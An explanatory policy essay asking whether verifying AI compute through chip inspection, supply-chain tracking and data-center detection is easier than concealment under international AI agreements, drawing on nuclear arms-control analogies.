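# Defense-Dominance in Compute Verification: Is Inspecting Hardware More Tractable Than Detecting Hidden AI Research?

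## What does it mean for compute verification to be defense-dominant?

Compute verification is defense-dominant if finding a violation is easier than hiding one. "Compute" means the processing power used to develop or run AI, and also the hardware that supplies it. Verifying it means gathering evidence about AI chips and data centers so that one party to an agreement can justifiably believe that another is keeping to the rules. Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit the most advanced AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that these drafts rely largely on controlling hardware. The usual reasoning is that outsiders can inspect a building full of machines but not an idea, a skill or an intention. The claim that compute verification is defense-dominant is a strong form of this reasoning.

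### What goes into a frontier model

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names data, algorithms and compute as the main drivers of progress in frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Data are the text, images, code and recorded tasks from which a model learns. Algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for improving it. Compute is the processing power used to carry out that procedure.

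In training, chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer has a file of weights, which anyone with access can copy far faster than the developer produced it. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, training historically dominated spending on computing capacity, while inference and ongoing research now appear to take a growing share. The same chips can often be used for training, inference, and research, which complicates an inspector's work.

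An AI chip is a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100 by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would do the same work. A data center houses the chips and the power supply, networking and cooling they need. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies will be about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. It projects that almost $1 trillion will go into data centers worldwide.

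Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). At a plausible training rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one H100 chip would need nearly 800 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand would need about a month.

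A compute threshold turns such a number into a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten define it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and note that an agreement can state it as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). A limit on the total applies to a training run, while a limit on speed applies to a facility, whether or not anyone is training a model there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use a looser threshold, calling the use of compute "large-scale" if it equals what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They also caution that such a rule is only a proxy for safety. Even if inspectors proved that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that staying under that number makes the model safe.

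### Three tasks that the debate often merges

In most proposals, owners of large amounts of compute first declare what they have and what they use it for, and inspectors then check whether the declarations are correct and complete. This involves three different tasks, and someone who claims that "AI agreements are verifiable" may mean any of them.

Finding undeclared hardware means looking for chips and data centers that someone has kept off the inspectors' list. Baker and colleagues also include hidden chips scattered over many locations, provided that a single entity controls them.

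In workload verification, inspectors already know where the hardware is and must establish what it is computing or has computed. An owner might describe a training run falsely, describe it honestly and hope nobody notices the breach, or run an extra workload without reporting it.

Detecting hidden research means finding secret work on better AI methods where an agreement prohibits it. The search may be for a few people, their notes and a modest number of chips. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development, thinks such research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programs. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

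Published frameworks divide the verification problem differently, and several leave out research. Wasil and colleagues look for two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized AI development, with training runs as the main example of the latter. Koopmanschap and Barten have three "sub-problems", all about chips: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. The argument for including research is that algorithms and data could keep improving if only chips were limited, and better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

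Hardware checks and research checks overlap somewhat. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to work logs, code and internal messages. These inspectors could check research in a known laboratory fairly directly. Hidden research in a laboratory they had not been told about is quite a different problem, because they could not inspect it. For that case the paper relies on a hardware check, which compares records of chip production and sales with what the visible projects have declared.

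Keeping the tasks apart also exposes weak links. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheater will take whichever route the inspectors watch least well. The chance of detection for the whole system is then roughly the lowest chance among its parts:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, …)

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch 95 percent of hidden data centers, 90 percent of prohibited workloads and 20 percent of hidden research projects. A cheater who could reach the same goal by any of these routes would choose hidden research and face a 20 percent risk of being caught. Raising the detection rate for data centers from 95 to 99 percent would not change that risk.

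That example depends on the routes having "the same goal," which for Baker and colleagues is a large amount of unmonitored computing. Hidden research instead produces a better method, and its owner may still need a large cluster to turn the method into a frontier model. Good hardware checks can therefore make up for poor research checks to an extent that depends on how much compute the better method still needs.

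### Verification stops short of enforcement

Verification establishes whether someone has broken the rules, and enforcement is the separate step of penalizing or stopping them. In nuclear nonproliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and mainly refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, usually through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues make the same division for AI, where the response to a breach might be sanctions, export controls or the other side ending its restraint.

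Some mechanisms would both verify compliance and enforce it, such as a chip that physically blocks prohibited work. Scher deliberately defines "verification" broadly enough to include preventive measures like this. If a party refuses to let inspectors in, Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, as governments do with nuclear inspections, or defining it as a violation in the agreement itself. The narrow meaning of verification, which covers gathering evidence of compliance but not enforcing it, is more useful for the question of defense-dominance, because an inspector could detect every breach of an agreement that no government was willing to enforce.

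### Where the idea comes from

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is a classic statement of the offense-defense balance, a concept from security studies. Jervis asked when states that only want to keep what they have can avoid arming against each other. The security dilemma makes this difficult, because many of the steps that make one state safer make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma is severe when offense has the advantage, meaning that conquering a neighbor's land is easier than holding one's own, and it eases when defense has the advantage.

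Jervis split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If less, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to attack or to wait. Technology and geography largely determine the answers, but governments can misjudge them. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

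In verification, the inspector defends the agreement and the cheater attacks it. The attack succeeds if a violation stays hidden long enough to benefit the cheater. Jervis's question about money applies almost unchanged: how much must inspectors spend to counter each dollar that a cheater spends on concealment?

The battlefield analogy is imperfect because a defender in battle usually has cover while the attacker crosses open ground, but in verification the cheater has the cover and picks the place, while the inspector has to search everywhere. If the defense dominates anyway, the reason must be that large amounts of hardware are hard to hide. Inspectors can report on what a state has, but only indirectly on what it intends. In a brief discussion of inspection, Jervis thought it could ease the security dilemma by calming immediate fears and giving warning of danger, but added that even a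 perfect system could not guarantee that the other side would stay peaceful.

Whether compute verification is defense-dominant is a separate question from whether AI favors attackers in war or cyberspace, where readers are most likely to have met the term. Even if AI made it much easier to break into computer networks, inspectors could still readily find large data centers, and the reverse is just as possible. The term also has several possible meanings in that other debate. Those given in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) include the propensity to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty or efficiency of an operation.

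### A label for a claim usually made in other words

"Defense-dominant" does not appear to be an established description of compute verification. People who work on the subject tend to make more modest claims. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes large computing resources as "easier to monitor" than data and algorithms. Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors can account for the use of AI chips less intrusively than the use of electricity or algorithms. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years.

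Two of these claims are comparisons, and the claim by Harack and colleagues is a conditional forecast. None of them amounts to a claim of defense-dominance, which would mean that the inspector beats the cheater. A room of chips can be easier to find than an idea and still be easy to hide, so hardware could be more tractable to inspect than research even if the inspector doesn't beat the cheater.

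Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject both. They describe the AI competition as one over chip time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity, and write that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing that sentence.) Their example is a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and drafts a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in inventory for an inspector to see. This is a good objection to policing what people use AI for, but a much weaker one to counting chips or noticing a very large training run. Dodge and Hochberg themselves treat chipmaking tools and advanced packaging as industrial chokepoints, although they add that chokepoints do not enforce themselves.

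### Three tests

Whether hardware inspection is defense-dominant depends on how likely it is to detect a violation, how many resources it takes to hide a violation compared with finding one, and whether detection comes before the violator benefits.

A probability of detection means little without a specified size of violation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects negotiators to fight over how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that current methods can find a large data center, but nobody has established that they work on a facility the size of a rack. They call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point" and express it as a compute threshold. A test of a method should also count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every warehouse in a country would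 catch every hidden data center but be useless. Daley treats the acceptable risk of a missed violation as a political decision, which technical evidence can narrow but not settle.

Jervis's test for cost compares the two sides' spending dollar for dollar. The cheater pays for concealment and loses whatever performance the concealment sacrifices. The inspectors pay for sensors and staff, and the inspected state has some of its secrets exposed. The ratio can shift even if inspection technology stays the same. As the compute needed for a violation falls, more actors can afford one, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as a result.

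Detection is less useful when it comes late. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are reliable and that arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. If inspectors learn of a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning". Shorter runs are also harder to catch. If each month of monitoring has a 20 percent chance of exposing a hidden run, independently of the other months, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, for a six-month run and about 49 percent for a three-month run. Real months are unlikely to be independent, since concealment that works in one month will probably work in the next, so both figures are optimistic.

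Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits by "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimate it from the state's stockpile and enrichment plants. As AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, AI has no mature equivalent, because nobody can reliably predict when a given amount of compute will yield a given capability. The three tasks also leave inspectors different amounts of time. A hidden data center benefits its owner only after the owner has built it and trained something in it. A prohibited workload on declared chips does so when the run ends. Hidden research can do so as soon as someone has had an idea and tested it, and an inspector who arrives afterwards cannot take the idea away.

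## Why might chips be easier to verify than knowledge or intent?

The case for inspecting chips rests on the premises that frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute, that this compute comes from physical machines that draw power, that outsiders can count and withhold these machines, and that few firms can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) gave an early full statement of the argument. The 2025 United Nations brief repeats it almost point for point, calling compute necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board wrote the brief, so it is not UN policy.

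### Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute

Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. The computation a dollar buys grew much more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which is why a frontier training run now requires an industrial building.

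They kept buying because the results were fairly predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws" in which a model's error falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly as

error ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is compute and a and b are constants for a given type of model. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same proportion. This is an observed regularity and does not prove that compute is indispensable. The constants depend on the algorithm, and better algorithms give a steeper curve.

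The premise also covers only large, general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with publicly available weights. If the danger lies in small specialized models, or in cheap changes to a large model that someone else trained, a check on large amounts of compute will miss it.

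### Outsiders can see and count the machines

A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Its building may cover several football fields, and the owner needs permits and an agreement for the electricity supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power requirement of all the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

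Chips also come in discrete units with published specifications. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is imperfect because chips often fall short of their published specifications, but no comparable conversion exists for ideas or talent.

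Estimating chip stocks from public data is much less exact than counting chips on site. Epoch AI works from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hidden cluster of ten thousand H100s would be only one two-thousandth of that stock, far too small to show up in such estimates. Public data can therefore show which companies and countries have a lot of compute, but to notice a missing cluster, inspectors would need to compare factory records with the chips in the racks.

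Compute is "excludable" because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also "rival", meaning that one person's use of a chip's capacity leaves less for everyone else. Rivalry helps inspectors because a chip in one data center cannot also be in another. Excludability mostly helps with enforcement, since it lets governments withhold chips from a violator. It also makes compute politically contested, as the United Nations brief acknowledges, because some governments already use export controls to keep chips from others.

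### Few firms can make them

Most AI companies use chips that they or their suppliers design and pay a foundry to make. A foundry is a factory that manufactures other firms' designs. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the foundry market for advanced chips and Samsung had the rest, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. The United Nations brief also puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them.

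TSMC's share of the foundry market, which covers all kinds of chips, including those for cars and phones, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. TSMC and Samsung together thus had about 78 percent, up from 74.3 percent in the 2023 figures that Sastry and colleagues used. Manufacturing has become slightly more concentrated overall, although SMIC grew fastest of the three.

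Chip design is less concentrated than it looked in 2024. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics processors at over 90 percent, but that category leaves out the chips that large technology companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' stated specifications. Inspectors with access only to Nvidia's sales records would miss Google's and Huawei's chips, and a complete count would need China's cooperation.

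Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. An agreement could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute by gaining access to a few companies, but the remainder is very large, since one percent of the stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

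### Hardware, knowledge and intent compared

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute scored "high" on all four. Algorithms scored "low" on detectability and excludability and "medium" on the other two, while talent scored "low" on quantifiability and "medium" on the rest. They did not rate intent, which is not an input to training, though an agreement may depend on it. The table below compares chips, knowledge and intent on similar criteria.

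| | Hardware | Knowledge | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | Only by manufacturing more | Files, almost for free; skills, slowly and by teaching | There is no object to copy, though others can come to share it |
| Can someone count it? | Yes, in chips or operations per second | Poorly | No |
| Can outsiders see it? | Large sites, usually; small sites, less reliably | Seldom, until someone publishes or uses it | Only indirectly, through words and actions |
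| Can someone take it away? | Yes, by seizing or disconnecting it | Hardly, once it has spread | No, though incentives may change it |

The biggest difference between hardware and knowledge is that knowledge is easy to copy. Once someone has downloaded a paper, deleting the original does not remove their copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Patent, contract and secrecy laws slow the spread of ideas, but they work poorly across borders and mainly constrain people who obey the law.

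Some knowledge lies in researchers' skills rather than in files. Talent is easier to observe than an algorithm because researchers can be in only one place at a time and their employers are often publicly known. But talent is very hard to measure, and even citation counts are a poor guide to what a scientist will discover next. Governments that respect privacy and freedom of association can also monitor researchers only within narrow limits.

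A trained model combines features of hardware and knowledge. Producing it takes a huge cluster, but anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore rate trained models "low" on detectability. The advantage of inspecting hardware is greatest before and during training and falls sharply once the weights leak or the developer releases them.

### Why capacity is observable and purpose is not

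Hardware sets a limit on what its owner can do, whatever the owner wants. If inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most computation it could have performed:

total operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

The H100's peak rate in a common 16-bit number format is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A thousand H100s running at that rate for 30 days would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4. Switching to 8-bit numbers would usually double the rate, raising the total to only about a quarter. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore rule out a training run of GPT-4's size at that site in that month without reading any code or trusting anyone's claims.

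Counting chips doesn't reveal their purpose. A thousand chips might be serving a chatbot, forecasting the weather or testing a prohibited training method, and their owner could change plans overnight without moving any of them. Inspectors can look for indirect evidence of purpose in documents, interviews and patterns of use, but they have to interpret all of it, and people can lie to them.

Computing capacity is also different from the capability of the resulting AI. Scaling laws predict a model's average error fairly well, but they predict less reliably whether it can do a particular task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Interpretability researchers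 try to determine what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

### How far chips resemble fissile material

Many advocates of compute verification compare chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. States have let inspectors check accounts of this material for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how much of that experience carries over to AI. (The same researcher later led the study by Baker and colleagues.)

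AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful and dangerous uses, so inspectors cannot treat possession alone as a violation. Both involve companies as well as governments, and both put inspectors close to secrets that the owner may legitimately want to protect. Both also rely on a scarce physical item whose quantity and location inspectors can check against written records. Sastry and colleagues extend the comparison to production. Mines and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which plants then enrich, while factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers then use to train models. Each stage is slow, costly and potentially open to monitoring.

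AI inspectors even have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Some steps in making advanced chips have a single supplier.

Baker concluded with "qualified optimism" that, for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, the main foreseeable problems could shrink to a size that nuclear arms control has managed before. This would require secure, affordable ways to check hardware while protecting secrets, and a limited initial inspection system that states could strengthen quickly. Baker called these preparations "tall orders", so the nuclear precedent is evidence of what states could achieve with a lot of work, rather than what inspectors can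 do now.

The main disanalogy is that uranium enrichment leaves physical evidence, whereas, as AI Frontiers puts it, "computations do not leave physical traces". Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium with a few percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. An inspector can measure a sample and learn how far it has been enriched, even if the work finished years ago. Centrifuges also scatter tiny particles that inspectors can collect and analyze. Baker found no obvious counterpart to this method in AI. A chip that spent a month training a prohibited model looks the same as one that spent the month answering customers' questions.

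Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is where processing happens, and that a data center is like an enrichment plant. The usual comparison to uranium therefore matches the chip with the wrong part of the nuclear process. The chip processes data, and the product is a file of weights that the owner can store somewhere else. An inspector who arrives after the training run can examine the chip but may never see the weights.

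As a result, accounting for chips also differs from accounting for uranium. Diverting ten kilograms of uranium leaves the store ten kilograms short, but if someone diverts a thousand chips to a prohibited run for a month and then returns them to normal work, every chip is still in its rack at the next inspection. The loss is a thousand chip-months of computing time. Inspectors would therefore need both an inventory of the chips and an account of how the owner used that time, based on records made while the chips were running.

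Other differences also favor the cheater. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. States with access to published weapon designs have often been unable to build a bomb because they still lacked the material and the expertise. By contrast, a moderately skilled person can use published weights to skip the expensive stage. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a serious threat to any nonproliferation system based on compute.

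### Small sites and unknown uses

The evidence that data centers are visible comes from very large ones and weakens quickly as sites shrink. At the power draw given above, 5,000 H100s would need a little over 6 megawatts before cooling and networking, about a quarter of what the 20,000-chip cluster needs. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner might build even a large site underground or inside another industrial facility, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

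An agreement would change what inspectors have to look for. Developers now favor a few very large sites because these are efficient, but someone breaking a treaty would have reason to use smaller sites and accept some inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Research on better methods may need even fewer chips.

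Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a data center could be almost anywhere, so the argument depends more on the concentration of manufacturing than on the visibility of buildings. Inspectors also need a reliable starting inventory, because monitoring a factory from today misses the millions of chips it has already shipped.

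Finding a data center also doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from other companies, according to Epoch AI, so a data center's owner may not be the developer using it. Most data centers run ordinary software alongside AI. Sastry and colleagues conclude that identifying the models inside would require owners to monitor and report how their machines are used, which raises privacy concerns.

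Instruments on the hardware would narrow down what a chip might be computing but would not establish it. The United Nations brief describes tamper-detecting meters that could report a chip's energy use and its communication with other chips, but not the content of the computation. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect it to be difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspector.

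## Could hidden chips and data centers be found?

Published work describes two approaches to finding undeclared hardware. Inspectors can follow chips from the factory and notice when some go missing, or they can search for the data centers that secretly house them. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to do both but rely mainly on following the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) 2026 *Summary* of their study repeats that preference.

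### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart describe a way of tracking chips that needs no new technology. Each country declares the data centers that hold AI chips, counts the chips, and lists their owners and locations in a registry. Inspectors visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If an owner could move chips and use them between visits, inspectors would also install cameras and control what leaves the site. Baker and colleagues propose continuing the sample checks until the chips are retired and destroyed, though they might exempt people who own only a few. They call the resulting record a chain of custody.

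Sampling is a cheap way to check declared chips. Suppose an owner has removed 1 percent of the chips at a large site. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing, and this hardly depends on whether the site has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But the inspector draws the sample from the registry, so it cannot reveal a chip that nobody ever registered. To notice those, inspectors have to compare the registry with total production:

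chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed

Subtracting the number of chips accounted for from the number made shows how many are missing, no matter where or how widely someone has scattered them. It doesn't show inspectors where to look, and the result is only as accurate as the figure for chips made.

A count of new chips could be very accurate. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could record the chips before they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that these factories need, which they think could prevent secret chip production for years.

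Counting chips at the factory does not show who ends up with them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but the alleged deception was about who was buying them. Inspectors would therefore need to follow chips all the way to a declared data center.

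Chips already sold are much harder to account for, because nobody kept a central record of where they went. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip smuggling at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Inspectors would have to reconstruct millions of these histories from sales records, owners' declarations and tips. They would also have only a poor estimate of the total. The world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, so an error of just 5 percent is a million, and public estimates are much less exact than that. The hidden compute that inspectors are looking for could easily be smaller than the error in the estimate.

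A registry that began with new chips would gradually cover more of the world's compute, but missing old chips would remain usable until they wore out. Scher and Thiergart expect that newly designed chips would need more than a year to replace existing ones as a large fraction of the total.

### Searching for the buildings

Satellite and aerial images can show construction work, large cooling systems and, in infrared, waste heat, but not what the machines inside are computing. They can't even show whether the machines contain AI chips, since ordinary servers also need power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart note that some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look distinctive, but they doubt this would expose a state determined to avoid attention.

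Wasil and colleagues had suggested that electricity use could reveal secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart reply that this works poorly for small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centers already had a capacity above 10 megawatts and that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so a 6-megawatt load would not be unusual. (These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and AI's share has probably grown since.) Computation per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years at that rate, new chips could do the same work with about 1.5 megawatts.

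Auditors can also look for hidden compute in financial records by checking whether an organization's cash flows add up, and suppliers of specialized data center parts can report who bought them. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which should make an auditor suspicious. Audits are less useful against a government that controls its own accounts. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each, 5,000 H100s cost $150 million, a small item in a large state's budget.

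Informants can reveal things that cameras can't, including what a building is for. A secret data center needs people to build, supply, guard and run it, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But nobody can predict how likely an informant is to come forward. That depends on how many people know about the data center and how loyal they are.

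Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits, supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to verification. They found that each one either covers too little or can clearly be evaded. Combining them still has some value, because evading each one usually takes more money and accomplices, which gives informants and intelligence agencies more opportunities to expose it.

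### Why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips

Their first reason is size. They think searching for data centers might work if an agreement only covered sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. But smaller sites matter too, because a violator could split a large run among clusters of around 5,000 chips. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide each cluster.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would restrict. A rule that made countries declare every data center above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, most without AI chips and some running classified government networks. Governments would resist opening those, and any inspectors they admitted would spend their time looking for AI chips anyway. Their third reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow.

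These are good reasons to track chips made after monitoring begins. They are weaker for the millions sold earlier, because inspectors can't notice that a chip is missing if it was never registered. They would have to find those chips through sales records, building searches and informants, which are less reliable. Scher and Thiergart write that locating existing chips would be quite difficult at first, and they recommend supplementing the registry by using national intelligence to look for data centers.

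Their standard is also demanding. They assume the violator is a capable state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. They want verification and enforcement to make a violation many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. A method that falls short of this standard could still catch a company or a less capable government.

### Six layers of verification

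Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers", three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully built, verify a whole agreement alone, covering both declared and undeclared hardware. The table shows what each layer would contribute, with a separate column for hidden hardware.

| Layer | How it works | Contribution against hidden hardware | Main weakness |
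|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Chips that refuse prohibited work wherever they are | Current features are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | None directly; needs a chain of custody or locked servers | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure power use, temperature and similar signals | None directly; needs a chain of custody or locked servers | Sensor readings give imprecise estimates |
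| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Reports from people who know of a secret site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Slips or contradictions about a secret site | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Evidence gathered without the other side's cooperation | Hard for third parties to confirm |

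In this scheme, a "locked" server or chip will not run workloads that break the rules and resists tampering. For example, it could need a digital license that is renewed regularly, so an undeclared data center would soon become useless.

The six layers are more likely to expose a violation if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 percent chance of doing so. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. If defeating one layer means defeating them all, the chance is still 30 percent.

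Baker and colleagues' description of the layers as "largely independent" fits the monitoring of known data centers better than the search for hidden ones. Inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to hardware they know about, so against hidden hardware both layers depend on a chain of custody or locked servers. Locked chips and servers are not fully separate safeguards either because, as Baker and colleagues point out, someone must first track down the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, to make sure the locks are in place. All three technical layers could therefore miss the same chips if nobody reached them in time.

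The three human layers also share a weakness, because a small, carefully vetted staff would make whistleblowers, revealing interviews and intelligence leaks all less likely. For hidden hardware, the six layers look more like two groups, one that depends on reaching the chips and one that depends on people talking.

The two groups strengthen each other. A state would need engineers to sabotage a chip's security features, and they might talk. AI development has also involved many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out those who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, although someone would still have to construct the building and install the machines.

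The human layers are also the closest to being ready. Whistleblower programs and interviews have precedents and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. They list unsolved problems for each: proving that a manufactured chip matches its published design, using network data to determine whether a cluster ran only what its owner declared, and estimating how much power an AI workload should use.

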